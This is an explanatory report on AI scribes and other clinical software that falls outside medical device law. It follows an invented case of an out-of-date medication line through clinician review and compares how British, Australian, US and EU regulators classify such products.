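# Clinician review of AI scribes and other clinical software outside medical device law

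## What are AI scribes, and what does "human in the loop" mean?

An AI scribe is software that listens to a medical consultation and drafts the written record of it. The clinician talks to the patient instead of typing, and soon after the visit a note appears under the usual headings, such as history, examination and plan. UK health bodies also call the software ambient voice technology, or AVT. A large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) composes the note from the conversation, whereas the speech-recognition programs doctors have long used only type out what they dictate.

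AI scribes appeal to clinicians as a way to save time, since many finish their notes in the evening. US hospitals have adopted them quickly. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) estimated from a national survey, run from April to October 2025, that 73% of non-federal US acute care hospitals used AI to document consultations. Among individual physicians, 28% reported using AI for billing codes, charts or visit notes in the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026).

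Most of the law on medical technology applies to medical devices. A medical device is a product, software included, that its maker intends for a medical purpose such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease. The maker's instructions, labelling and advertising establish that intended purpose. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* explains that the intended purpose determines whether a product counts as a device. Many scribes are sold as a way to write notes, so they fall outside the definition. For these scribes, the main protection against a wrong draft is the clinician who reads it.

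### One consultation, step by step

An invented case shows where that protection can work and fail. Mrs Carter, 61, sees her GP about a painful knee. Near the end she mentions that she stopped taking ramipril, her blood pressure tablet, a month ago because it gave her a cough. (A dry cough is a well-known side effect of ACE inhibitors such as ramipril.) The GP says they will check her blood pressure in a few weeks and prescribe something else if she needs it. The scribe's draft note lists "ramipril 5 mg once daily" under current medication and leaves out the cough.

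The omission could have started with the recording. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* (Meijer and de Jong, 2026) describes the use of the scribe built into the Epic record system at OLVG, an Amsterdam hospital. The doctor asks the patient's permission and taps a phone that serves only as a microphone. If Mrs Carter made her remark while she was pulling on her coat, the phone may not have picked it up. Only she and her GP could know that something was missing, and neither is likely to replay the audio. Some clinicians guard against this by repeating things aloud. *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe* (Cresswell, Rose and colleagues, 2026), an evaluation of a pilot in the English Midlands, quotes a GP who described speaking "as if there was a ghost in the room". If Mrs Carter's GP had answered "so the cough made you stop the ramipril", the software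 would have had a second chance to capture what she said.

Speech-recognition software then turns the sound into a transcript. Some of its mistakes are obvious. Meijer and de Jong saw the stomach drug pantoprazole transcribed as *plantenzorg*, Dutch for plant care, and the heart drug nebivolol as a statement that the patient reports no fun. Other mistakes produce sentences that still make sense. Rebecca Andrews, a physician interviewed for TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows*, pointed to "do" and "don't", which sound alike but have opposite meanings. If the software confuses them, "I don't take the ramipril now" becomes a statement that she does. The GP could catch this by opening the transcript, if the product displays one, and NHS England advises buyers to ask whether users can read and correct it. A transcript doesn't help if the error occurred before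 the software picked up the words. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, two commercial scribes processed simulated visits with an interpreter, and 11 of 20 interpreter errors reached one product's notes and 12 of 20 reached the other's.

Next the language model writes the draft, which takes 15 to 60 seconds at OLVG. *For the record*, a review of the technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, points out that a person or software has to judge at this step what is clinically relevant and what can safely be left out. For example, a passing remark about tablets during a visit about a knee is easy to drop.

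The ramipril line may have come from the existing record. A scribe with access to the chart can use it to fill gaps, which Meijer and de Jong count as a clear advantage. For example, if the patient mentions a "diuretic", the draft can give the documented prescription, furosemide 20 mg once daily. The same access would supply Mrs Carter's ramipril, because the record still lists her as taking it. A scribe without access could still get the ramipril from the record if a clinician pasted it in. At one outpatient clinic in the Midlands study, researchers watched a clinician paste the medical history, current medications and test results from the record into the scribe.

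An omission is something clinically relevant that came up in the consultation but is missing from the note. A hallucination is content in the note that nobody said or observed, such as an examination that never took place, an example given in *Beyond human ears*, an article on the risks of scribes. Mrs Carter's note omits the cough and her decision to stop. The ramipril line is harder to classify because nobody said it, but if it came from an out-of-date list, the model did not make it up. Researchers draw these boundaries differently, which is one reason published error rates are hard to compare. The pilot in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, for instance, counted accidental inclusions separately from hallucinations.

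The GP now begins clinician review, which means reading, correcting and approving the draft before anyone files it, sends it or acts on it. This is the best chance of catching the error, because the GP heard what Mrs Carter said. Clinicians in the Midlands pilot did a lot of editing at this stage, cutting irrelevant detail and adding things the software had missed, including medication doses. But nothing in the draft shows that the cough is missing. The GP can see the ramipril line, but it looks right because it gives the correct drug and dose, and the GP has seen it in the record at every visit for years.

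Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, makes a mistaken line in an AI draft even easier to miss. NHS England lists it among the risks of scribes. Meijer and de Jong noticed a similar habit in themselves. Specialists tend to sign junior doctors' notes after a quick scan, but Meijer and de Jong found this unsafe with AI drafts, where every line needs reading because the mistakes are unexpected.

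Sign-off, the next step, is the recorded act of approving the note, usually with a click. By itself, it is no evidence that anyone read the text, because the signature looks the same however long the clinician spent checking.

Mrs Carter could have caught the error too. KFF Health News described a Pennsylvania doctor who showed her patient the AI summary at the end of the visit. The patient could also read the note at home on the practice's online portal. If the GP had shown Mrs Carter the screen, she would probably have said at once that she no longer takes ramipril. If the GP finished the note after she had left, then to correct it she would have to log in, read through a page about her knee to the drug list, and contact the practice.

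If neither of them notices, the wrong line goes into the record. A scribe integrated with the record system enters the text directly. With a stand-alone product, the clinician copies and pastes the text into the record, which gives them another chance to check it but, as NHS England warns, can also introduce errors.

### Where the wrong line goes next

From here on most readers of the note were not in the room. The software can also turn the note into other things. NHS England's list of functions includes referral and patient letters, clinical codes, entries in the record, and suggested actions such as referrals. Some vendors go further. In *The doctor's AI will see you now*, from The Infinite Loop by Nebius, Shiv Rao, founder of the scribe company Abridge, claims that its product can place prescriptions and orders for scans from what the doctor says during the visit. For Mrs Carter, the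 line could travel like this:

| Later use | Who could still notice | If nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| Referral letter about the knee | The secretary who prepares it, with only the note to check against; Mrs Carter, if she gets a copy | The hospital lists ramipril as a current drug and may give it to her if she is admitted |
| Suggested repeat prescription | The GP who approves it; a pharmacist who sees that she has stopped collecting it | The record gains fresh evidence that she takes the drug |
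| Clinical codes | A coder, again with only the note | No entry for the side effect exists, so nothing warns a doctor who later picks another ACE inhibitor |
| Blood pressure check by a colleague | Anyone who asks her what she is taking | The colleague sees a high reading "on ramipril" and raises the dose, or adds a second drug to one she does not take |

The blood pressure check is the most dangerous of these and also the easiest place to correct the error, since one ordinary question would be enough. *Socio-Technical Risks of Clinical Speech-to-Text Systems* (Elsayed, 2026) describes how errors persist when clinicians copy text from one note to the next, and how they go on to affect clinical decisions, billing and legal documentation. After three visits, three notes say that Mrs Carter takes ramipril, and a clinician is less likely to ask her about it.

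Her own GP may be no better placed by then. A few clinicians in the Midlands study found that reading an AI summary did not remind them of the consultation the way their own notes did. One GP estimated that reading through the last visit would take five minutes, compared with 20 seconds to glance at brief personal notes. These are interview remarks from a small, short pilot, not measurements, but they bear on how much a later reader would notice.

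### Other tools that rely on the same check

Scribes are the most common of several kinds of clinical software whose output a clinician is supposed to check. In the survey that Richwine and colleagues analysed, 42% of hospitals used AI to draft messages to patients on the online portal, 45% to generate or suggest billing codes from the chart, and about a third to summarise the chart when one nurse hands over to another. AI decision support, meaning software that gives a clinician information or recommendations about a patient's diagnosis or treatment, was used by 54%. That figure includes products whether or not the law treats them as devices.

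These tools read the record, so they rely on whatever a scribe has put there. Suppose Mrs Carter writes to ask whether she can take ibuprofen for her knee. A drafted reply may warn her about combining it with ramipril. A decision-support tool may recommend the next drug for a patient whose blood pressure is high despite ramipril. Each suggestion follows from the false premise that she takes ramipril, and a clinician who checks the reasoning but not the premise will approve it.

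The line between writing a note and giving advice is also less clear than product names suggest. Meijer and de Jong once found "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in a draft note for a cardiology visit, though the patient had only described a history of cancer. NHS England warns that users who type free-text instructions into a scribe may unintentionally get output beyond the product's intended purpose. It wants suppliers to build in limits that stop the product from suggesting diagnoses, especially if it is not registered as a medical device.

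### What "human in the loop" means

In the strict sense, "human in the loop" means that a person must approve an AI output before it takes effect. NHS England sets this rule for scribes, requiring users to review and approve any output before further action. Mrs Carter's note therefore stays out of the record until her GP approves it.

The phrase also has a looser use. In its 2019 ethics guidelines, the European Commission's expert group on AI defined human-in-the-loop as "the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle of the system" (quoted in Kramer Levin's *European Commission issues ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*). This definition requires that a person be able to intervene, but not that they review each decision. A scribe that files every draft at midnight unless the doctor objects would arguably meet it, because the doctor could have stepped in each time. Mrs Carter's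 note could still enter the record without anyone having opened it.

In monitoring with power to intervene, the system runs without case-by-case approval while a person watches how it behaves and can correct or stop it. The expert group calls this kind of role human-on-the-loop. In a group of GP practices, this person might be a safety officer who sees several reports of outdated drugs in notes and switches off the link between the scribe and the medication list. That would protect later patients, but it wouldn't help Mrs Carter unless someone also went back to her note.

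Audit happens after the outputs have taken effect. NHS England asks organisations for ongoing audits of clinical documentation. An auditor who compared Mrs Carter's note with the recording would quickly find the error, but could not detect it from the note alone. OLVG deletes the audio after a week, so an auditor there could not check last quarter's notes against it. Early deletion protects patients' privacy but limits what an audit can detect. NHS England therefore advises buyers to ask how long a product keeps audio, transcripts and final outputs.

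An organisation can use all of these together, and how much it needs depends on what an error could do. In its May 2026 checklist on human intervention, the European Data Protection Supervisor, the data protection authority for EU institutions, calls for more formal and fail-safe oversight where the risk to people is high and accepts lighter methods where it is low (EDPS, 2026). Risk can also vary within one clinical note, where a wrong drug matters much more than a clumsy sentence about the knee. This fits Elsayed's proposal that, before signing, clinicians should at minimum check the medication list, the problems, the plan and the key negatives (symptoms or findings the patient does not have). Under that proposal, Mrs Carter's GP would at least have looked closely at the ramipril line.

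The law firm DLA Piper, commenting on the EDPS checklist, observes that a person may be "in the loop" in a governance document but have little time or information in the real workflow. A GP who signs Mrs Carter's note without reading it because the next patient is waiting still meets the formal requirement for approval.

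## When is an AI scribe outside medical device law?

In Great Britain, an AI scribe is outside medical device law if its maker intends it only to document the consultation, for instance by transcribing or summarising it or drafting a letter from it. If the maker designs or advertises the scribe to help with diagnosis or treatment, it is a medical device. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK's device regulator, set out this position in its guidance *Ambient voice technology-enabled products*, published on 29 July 2026. Fifteen months earlier, NHS England had told buyers that software that writes summaries would probably be a device.

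### What the manufacturer intends

In Britain the intended-purpose test comes from the Medical Devices Regulations 2002. The MHRA stresses that the choice of technology does not determine whether a product is a medical device. Use by a doctor in a clinic does not alone make a scribe a device either.

The MHRA compares scribes with software that reproduces a medical text on a screen. A doctor may use the text to reach a diagnosis, but the software only reproduces it, so it has no medical purpose of its own. The MHRA reasons the same way about software that summarises a meeting of clinical experts, however much the summary helps them decide.

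A summary differs from a digitised textbook, though, because the software has to choose what goes into it. In *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*, the Royal College of Physicians, a professional body for doctors, calls scribes "inference machines" that judge which parts of a conversation matter. The MHRA accepts that a summary can be valuable to clinical decisions, but considers a scribe a medical device only if its maker also intends it for a medical purpose.

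A disclaimer such as "this product is not for diagnosis" does not keep software outside medical device law if the manufacturer makes or implies a medical claim elsewhere, even in a sales presentation. The MHRA also discounts such statements because it ranks warnings as the weakest way to reduce a risk. It expects manufacturers to try design changes and other protections first, including against misuse they could reasonably foresee.

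Accidental output, such as the chemotherapy advice in Meijer and de Jong's cardiology draft, is harder to classify. According to the MHRA, neither unintended output nor user misuse inherently gives a product a new purpose. The manufacturer is still expected to make the product behave as described and to consider what a reasonable user would expect of it. So a scribe can occasionally give unintended treatment advice and remain a non-device tool, meaning clinical software outside the legal definition of a device.

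Some people in the field want a product's functions to count for more. In February 2026 the MHRA held a workshop for manufacturers, clinicians and regulators under its AI Airlock programme, which examines how device rules work for new AI products. Participants discussed AI systems that tell a user outright "You have this disease". The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* records that they felt such a product's status should ultimately depend on its actual functions and risks, whatever its maker had declared. The workshop's conclusions are not MHRA policy.

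### The MHRA's nine examples

The MHRA illustrates the line with nine hypothetical products. Five are outside device law and four are inside it.

| Example | What the product does | Does a clinician review the output? | Device? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Transcribes the consultation | Yes | No |
| 2 | Summarises the consultation | Yes, before the summary enters the record | No |
| 3 | Sorts information from the consultation into problem lists, medication lists and similar fields, and may point out missing data | Yes | No |
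| 4 | Suggests clinical codes for terms that someone said aloud | Yes | No |
| 5 | Drafts a letter or discharge summary, using the consultation and the patient's record | Yes | No |
| 6 | Summarises the consultation and offers "generated insights" that suggest diagnoses, follow-up or treatment | Yes | Yes |
| 7 | Does the same as Example 2, but its maker claims that it guides diagnosis and improves outcomes | Yes | Yes |
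| 8 | Saves the transcript to the record, decides which follow-up tests the patient needs and orders them | No | Yes |
| 9 | Drafts a report from dictation or conversation and test results, and suggests diagnoses | Yes, but it may show little or none of its reasoning | Yes |

Examples 2 and 7 are the same software, a summariser that is a medical device if the company promises better patient outcomes but not if it sells the product as a way to save typing. Example 7 supports the Royal College of Physicians' objection that regulators could treat similar products differently because of their marketing. The distinction makes some sense, since a doctor who has read that a summary "guides diagnosis" may rely on it more. But a company can also take its product out of regulation by toning down its website, without correcting any of the mistakes in its notes.

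The product in Example 6 is a device, even though its maker describes it as administrative and warns in the interface that the insights do not replace traditional methods of diagnosis or treatment. It is a device because users can ask for suggested diagnoses and the sales material discusses the feature.

Whether a non-device scribe can offer a code depends on what people say out loud. If Mrs Carter's GP says "you've had an ACE inhibitor cough", the scribe can offer the matching code. If the GP says only "that sounds like the tablets", a scribe that works out the diagnosis and codes it goes beyond Example 4, where the software deduces nothing from implicit information.

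For Mrs Carter, Examples 3 and 5 matter most. A non-device scribe may fill in a current medication list and bring in information from the patient's record. Either function could have put "ramipril 5 mg once daily" into her note. The MHRA treats both as administrative as long as the maker does not intend the software to derive or recommend anything new that affects the clinician's decisions. The ramipril line is out of date rather than new, and the MHRA's distinction does not cover out-of-date information.

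A scribe that qualifies as a device also needs a risk class. In Britain, software goes into Class I, the lowest, unless a specific rule puts it higher. For scribes, the relevant rule covers "direct diagnosis". That rule moves a product up to Class IIa, and the manufacturer must then get a certificate from an approved body, an outside organisation that assesses devices. The MHRA reads "direct diagnosis" broadly. It may include a scribe that estimates the probability of a disease from the conversation, if the maker intends clinicians to rely on the figure when they choose treatment. It also includes products that, according to their makers, support clinicians in diagnostic tasks, so even the plain summariser in Example 7 could need a certificate because of its advertising.

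### Does clinician review decide the question?

A clinician reads and corrects the output in all five non-device examples and in three of the four device examples. A scribe that suggests diagnoses is a device even if a doctor checks every suggestion, so clinician review cannot by itself keep a product outside medical device law.

It is less clear whether a lack of review alone can bring a product under medical device law. The scribe from the previous section files every draft at midnight unless the doctor objects. Suppose it does nothing else, such as suggesting diagnoses or ordering tests. The MHRA's only example of an unreviewed product also chooses and orders tests, so we cannot tell whether the lack of review or the test ordering made it a device.

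The statutory definition suggests that the midnight scribe is not a device. A device needs a medical purpose, and filing a transcript has the same purpose whether or not anybody has read it. The MHRA relies on their purpose to explain why plain transcripts and summaries are not devices, and does not mention review. It treats the test-ordering product as a device, stressing that the software takes actions that amount to diagnosing or treating a patient, which filing a note does not obviously do.

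Other passages point the opposite way. The MHRA mentions the clinician's review in its reasons for treating structured data, suggested codes and draft letters as non-devices. It also says that the test-ordering product takes actions a clinician "would otherwise take or oversee", and approving a note is something clinicians do. On the day of publication, the MHRA's chief executive and NHS England's chief digital officer sent NHS organisations a joint letter, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (NHS England, 2026). They described the non-device products as ones that transcribe, summarise, draft or suggest codes "for review by a clinician", and listed support for "automated clinical actions" among the purposes that make a product a device. They did not say whether filing a note is a clinical action. In *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026), the technology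 trade association techUK gives placing orders as its example of automated action without review.

The MHRA's guidance does not settle whether a summariser is a medical device if no clinician checks its output. The MHRA presents its examples as illustrations, does not claim that they are exhaustive, and invites manufacturers who are in doubt to contact it. The wording of the Regulations seems to favour the view that such a summariser is not a device. The awkward consequence is that a company could remove the clinician's check without bringing the product under the regulator. In the NHS, the product would still be subject to NHS England's separate requirement that users approve outputs before anyone acts on them.

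Where the MHRA does consider review, it treats it as part of the product's design: the maker provides the draft "for" a clinician to review. If clinicians sign every draft unread, the scribe is still not a device, because the maker's intention has not changed. The MHRA expects manufacturers to guard against foreseeable misuse, but its guidance does not cover the safe use of non-device products, and it refers readers in England to NHS England.

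### The 2025 position and the 118 products

The health technology news site HTN quoted NHS England's original guidance, from April 2025, in *Ambient voice technology guidance launched by NHSE to support adoption*. Products that only produced a text transcript were "likely not medical devices", while those that used generative AI to process or summarise the text "likely would qualify as a medical device" and would need MHRA registration. NHS England took a firmer position in June 2025. According to SSLMCs, an organisation of the local committees that represent GPs, it told practices that any scribe that summarised consultations needed at least Class I status. The Royal College of Physicians says suppliers also needed Class I registration to join NHS England's registry of scribe suppliers.

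Few suppliers seemed to meet that standard, or at least to advertise that they did. *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device*, a preprint, identified 118 scribes on offer to UK clinicians by searching the web, procurement portals and the MHRA's public register between 1 and 15 November 2025. Suppliers explicitly claimed that nine were Class I devices, and the researchers could definitely find six of these on the register, under the same company name or a clearly linked one.

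The other 109 were not necessarily breaking the law. Clinicians in the UK could not get access to 15 of the products, some may have offered only transcription, and a company can register a device without mentioning it on its website. (The preprint's four availability groups add up to 121 products, which suggests some double counting.) The survey does show how hard it was for a GP to find out whether a product complied with the law. The researchers would have had to contact the vendor or book a demonstration to learn more about 51 of the products. Most products (88) came with a data protection statement, but vendors rarely supplied evidence to back it up.

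After the MHRA published its guidance in July 2026, most of these suppliers no longer had to explain the missing registration, as long as their products were limited to documentation. People disagree about whether the guidance was a change. The law firm Mills & Reeve, in *AVT* (2026), says it only clarifies how the MHRA applies existing rules, much like the MHRA's earlier guidance on other borderline products. techUK agrees that the law is the same and describes the old insistence on device status as "always a cautionary, interim position". The Royal College of Physicians calls the guidance a departure from what the NHS had previously required.

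The official answer changed for suppliers and hospitals, even though Parliament did not amend the 2002 Regulations. The 2025 text came from NHS England, which buys and oversees services but does not decide what a device is. Yet readers in 2025 did not take it as a buyer's temporary precaution. Madelin Sinclair McAusland, in *AI-Enabled Ambient Scribing in Healthcare* on the website of the law firm Burges Salmon, thought that it matched the MHRA's own view, and wrote that scribes are devices where they produce summaries "which are used for a medical purpose". Almost any clinical note meets that test. The 2026 guidance depends on what the maker intends, which leaves most summaries outside device law.

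NHS England has since revised its guidance to match. For its registry, NHS England now expects MHRA registration "as applicable". techUK points out that individual trusts can still make device status a condition of purchase.

### Australia looked at what the products do

Australia's regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), applies nearly the same test. Its guidance on "digital scribes" has eight examples that closely follow the MHRA's first eight, and the TGA rejects general disclaimers in almost the same words. It also counts technical documentation and the way a reasonable user would use the product as evidence of purpose.

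Both regulators allow a non-device scribe to draft a letter with information from the patient's record, but the TGA adds that the product must not determine what is relevant in that record. If Mrs Carter's scribe searched her chart and picked out the ramipril as worth mentioning, it would fall outside the TGA's example, whereas a scribe that copied in her whole medication list would probably fit. The TGA does not say that every such selection makes a scribe a device. Its table of functions treats a scribe as a device when it selects or prioritises information to suggest a diagnosis or treatment. Still, the TGA comes closer than the MHRA to addressing the Royal College's worry about software that decides what matters.

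The TGA has also examined the market, which the November 2025 survey could study only from the outside. In 2025 the TGA reported that developers described their scribes as tools for summarising, while users said the scribes often proposed diagnoses or treatments beyond those the clinician had identified. *TGA weighs in on AI discussions*, from the Royal Australian College of General Practitioners (RACGP), quotes the regulator's conclusion that such products met the definition of a device and were "potentially being supplied in breach of the Act". A review of individual scribes followed. In August 2026 Tracey Duffy, who heads the TGA's product quality division, told a conference in Sydney that the review had found "scope creep", AI that influenced clinicians' decisions, and weak monitoring of products already in use. She said the regulator was moving from education to enforcement, according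 to The Medical Republic's *TGA flags compliance action on AI scribes as review finds safety concerns* (2026).

The TGA's results came out by the end of October. Information Age's *AI medical scribes could face Australian regulatory hurdle* (2026) reports that the TGA identified about 100 suppliers, sent them a voluntary survey that drew 40 responses, and then focused on the 12 most widely used products, from companies including Heidi, Lyrebird and Microsoft. Eight of the 12 had functions likely to make them medical devices. The TGA needed more information about two others and considered the remaining two unlikely to be devices. It noted that many of the products had begun as transcription or administrative tools and that some suppliers might never have considered device rules.

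The TGA chose those products for their popularity, so the proportion may not hold for the other 90 or so suppliers. Calling a product a "likely" device is also not a final legal finding, and the review did not measure whether the extra functions harmed anyone. But the result weakens the assumption that a scribe in everyday use is probably an administrative tool. Clinicians at an Australian practice who bought a popular scribe to write notes may well have one that also gives advice, which they would have to check differently from a record of what they had said.

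A supplier in this position can stop supplying the product, remove the functions that make it a device, or apply to include it in the Australian Register of Therapeutic Goods. Some scribes may also qualify for an exemption for decision support. To qualify, a scribe must only make recommendations to a health professional, must not replace clinical judgement or analyse information from another medical device, and must display how it arrived at each recommendation. An exempt product needs no entry in the register, but the TGA still regulates it as a device. The supplier must notify the TGA and be able to show that the product meets the general standards for safety and performance. Harradine's *Software and AI compliance and reforms* lists the powers the TGA can use against suppliers who do none of this, from warning letters and infringement notices to civil penalties and criminal prosecution.

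### The United States and the European Union

In the United States, section 520(o) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act excludes several software functions from the definition of a device. Congress added the section through the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. One exclusion covers administrative support for a health care facility, such as billing, claims and appointment schedules. A scribe that proposes billing codes from a finished note arguably qualifies for this exclusion.

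Another exclusion covers electronic patient records, to the extent that the software transfers, stores, converts or displays the equivalent of a paper chart. It applies only if health professionals, or people they supervise, created, stored, transferred or reviewed the records, and the records are part of health information technology certified under a federal programme. The maker must also not intend the function to interpret or analyse records for diagnosis or treatment.

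Congress wrote the record exclusion before large language models could draft a clinical note, and it fits scribes imperfectly because composing a new entry from a conversation is different from displaying a chart or converting its format. A stand-alone product whose text the clinician pastes into the record could also have trouble meeting the certification condition. However, a maker may not need the exclusion. The basic US definition of a device requires an intended medical use, and a company that sells its scribe purely for note-taking can argue that the product does not meet that definition. The record exclusion lists clinician review as only one of four alternatives, so if a professional created or stored the record, the wording does not also require a professional to have reviewed it. The Food and Drug Administration can bring a record function back under device law if it finds that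 the function is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. Decision support has its own exclusion, which depends on whether the clinician can check the basis for a recommendation.

The EU has no settled answer for scribes. Its Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which also applies in Northern Ireland, relies on the manufacturer's intended purpose, as British law does. Its classification rules are stricter, because software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions generally goes into Class IIa or higher and so needs assessment by a notified body, the EU counterpart of an approved body. The Legal 500's *Navigating The Tricky Borders Of AI Scribes In Healthcare* (2026) reports considerable variation in how people classify scribes. Some have concluded that a scribe which only writes a first draft for the doctor to confirm might not be a device. The article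 also describes a push to treat scribes as devices, and even as devices that need outside assessment, and highlights recent activity by the Swedish Medical Products Agency. It predicts that how clinicians use the output in practice will be decisive. If that is right, the same scribe could be a device in Northern Ireland but not in Great Britain.

Whether a scribe is a medical device also affects whether the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act requires human oversight. Article 14 obliges providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, and it mentions automation bias. According to The Legal 500, an AI medical tool is high-risk if it is a medical device or a safety component of one and the MDR also requires a notified body to assess it. A non-device scribe meets neither condition, so the duty does not apply unless the scribe falls under one of the Act's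 separately listed high-risk uses, which include emergency triage but not note-writing. The duty also does not apply to a scribe that is a device but does not need a notified body's assessment.

The Act's provision on automation bias therefore does not cover the scribes that depend most on a clinician's attention. For high-risk scribes, the EU extended some of the Act's deadlines in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI.

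### Which duties fall away

In Britain, the manufacturer of a non-device scribe does not have to register it with the MHRA or show that it meets the safety and performance requirements for devices. The scribe also needs no certificate from an approved body, but many scribes would not need one even as devices, because Class I manufacturers declare compliance themselves, with no outside examination first. TORTUS, a scribe that took part in the MHRA's AI Airlock, is a self-declared Class I device. When NHS England insisted on Class I status in 2025, it therefore required registration and continuing legal duties, but not an independent test of the notes.

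The larger loss is the manufacturer's duties after a product is in use. A device manufacturer must carry out post-market surveillance, collecting and analysing information about how the product performs in use, and must report serious incidents to the MHRA. The AI Airlock report confirms that the surveillance obligations in the 2002 Regulations do not apply to products that are not devices.

Suppose thirty practices use the same scribe, and in each practice it copies a discontinued drug into one note. Each practice may see an isolated slip and correct it. The company is best placed to notice the pattern, and the law requires it to look for one if the scribe is a device. Otherwise, whether anyone looks depends on the company's policy and its contracts with customers. Participants at the workshop raised the related concern that a low error rate in testing can still put many patients at risk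 when large numbers of clinicians use the product.

Scribes outside medical device law are still subject to other rules. In the NHS, the clinical safety standard DCB0129, which requires manufacturers of health software to assess and manage clinical risk, applies whether or not a scribe is a device, according to Ashfords' *AI‑enabled ambient scribing in the NHS*. Its companion, DCB0160, places similar duties on the hospital or practice that deploys the tool, which has to keep a safety case and a hazard log. Data protection law applies too. NHS England's registry collects evidence from suppliers about performance monitoring and safeguards against misuse, but suppliers certify themselves, and NHS England makes only preliminary checks that the submissions are complete. In their July letter, NHS England and the MHRA also told boards to make sure contracts let them audit the supplier and deal with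 changes in functionality, including when the supplier updates the AI model. A large hospital trust may be able to negotiate those terms, but a small GP practice will find it harder.

Participants in the MHRA workshop spoke positively of additional oversight for non-device products in health care. They also proposed that manufacturers publish a "Disqualification Statement" explaining why their product is not a device and how they stop it from taking on device functions. The MHRA could not enforce such statements, because the products are outside its remit.

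On 6 August 2026 the Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which examines patient safety risks in England, announced an investigation into AI scribes in adult hospital care. It will examine how scribes have contributed or may contribute to harm, and how people understand accountability for the scribes' safety locally and nationally. Mills & Reeve expects the work to concentrate on products that are not devices and so lack the extra surveillance. The investigators plan to report in summer 2027.

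## What must software let a clinician check when it recommends a diagnosis or treatment?

In the United States, software that recommends a diagnosis or treatment can stay outside medical device law if, among other conditions, it lets the clinician check the basis for the recommendation. Congress set these conditions in the 21st Century Cures Act, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explained how it interprets them in final guidance published in 2022 and 2026. In Britain, a scribe that recommended a diagnosis or treatment would be a device even if the clinician could check the basis for the recommendation.

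### The four criteria

The decision-support exclusion is section 520(o)(1)(E). Govinfo, the US government's publisher of official documents, has the full text. The FDA divides the exclusion into four criteria, and software must meet all of them to qualify. Most of the examples below come from the FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

| Criterion | What Congress requires | Meets it | Fails it |
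|---|---|---|---|
| Images and signals | The maker does not intend the software to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a laboratory instrument or sensor | Software that uses one blood glucose result from the record | Software that analyses a glucose monitor's readings every 30 minutes |
| Medical information | The software displays, analyses or prints information about a patient, or other medical information such as guidelines | Software that uses a radiologist's written report | Software that uses information nobody can trace to accepted sources |
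| Recommendations | The software supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment | A ranked list of treatments for an irregular heart rhythm | An insulin dose calculator for patients |
| Independent review | The software enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, and the maker does not intend them to rely primarily on it | Treatment options for kidney failure, with the guideline and an account of how the patient fits it | A ranked list of depression treatments without the full studies behind it |

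The boundaries are less clear than they appear in the table. The FDA accepts that single measurements and continuous monitoring lie on a continuum, and it counts five consecutive heartbeat intervals from a portable monitor as a pattern.

Sound is the difficult input for scribes. At a town hall for industry in March 2026, the moderator asked about software that analyses a patient's voice in a short recording and makes recommendations about mental health. Aneesh Deoras, an FDA official, replied that it would probably fail both the images-and-signals and the medical-information criteria (transcript of the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, 2026). A tool that draws conclusions from how a patient sounds would therefore probably be a device, while one that draws on what the patient says could be outside device law, even if both use the same recording.

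Congress applied the criteria to each function of a product separately. If a scribe also has a panel that suggests diagnoses, the FDA can regulate the panel as a device, but not a note-writing function that falls outside the device definition. The FDA may still consider how the notes affect the panel's safety, which matters when the panel bases its suggestions on a wrong medication list in the notes.

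### What the maker should tell the clinician

The FDA recommends several kinds of information that would help a product meet the independent-review criterion. These recommendations are not binding, and a maker may use another approach that enables the same review.

Suppose a clinician in the United States sees that Mrs Carter's blood pressure is high and opens a tool that lists drugs to consider next. The tool's maker should state what the tool is for, which professionals should use it and which patients it covers. The maker should also list the inputs the tool needs and explain how to obtain them, why they are relevant and how good the data must be.

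The maker should then explain in plain language how it developed and tested the method, including the general approach (for example, an expert panel, a pooled analysis of studies or machine learning). The doctor should be able to see whether the data came from patients like those at the clinic and how the tool performed in validation studies.

The last recommendation is that the output show relevant facts about Mrs Carter and warn of any missing, corrupted or unexpected data. The FDA adds that it helps clinicians to see how the software applied its logic to her, for example by matching her details to the conditions in a guideline.

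If the tool displays "current medication: ramipril 5 mg", a clinician can ask whether the patient still takes it. The software would not flag the entry, because nothing is missing from the medication list. The FDA says the inputs should not omit material information, but neither the tool nor its maker can detect that the list is out of date.

Two examples in the guidance show how much disclosure the FDA expects. Both describe tools that use a patient's diagnosis and demographics to search a database of clinical studies and rank approved treatments. The first, for choosing chemotherapy, is not a device. It explains how it selected the studies, identifies the full reports, summarises the strength of each study, points out those that best match the patient, and gives the basis for the ranking and the warnings on the drug labels. The second, for depression, shows the clinician which patient information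 it used. The FDA treats it as a device only because it does not provide the full study reports, identify the best-matching studies or include the warnings.

In another example, software suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. Despite the size of the dataset, it falls short because the maker has not adequately disclosed what the software takes from the record, how the cases varied by site, breast density or ethnicity, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

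Few clinicians will read several trial reports during an appointment. In its 2026 guidance, the FDA tries to address this by telling software makers to avoid information overload, put the details that matter most to the decision first and make the rest available. The law firm Covington expects developers to struggle to balance transparency and usability, especially for complex algorithms (*5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026).

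### Why urgent uses fail

The FDA regards a sepsis alarm as a device, no matter how much information the alarm discloses. The agency reasons that a clinician who must act immediately is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation, so the software cannot enable an independent review.

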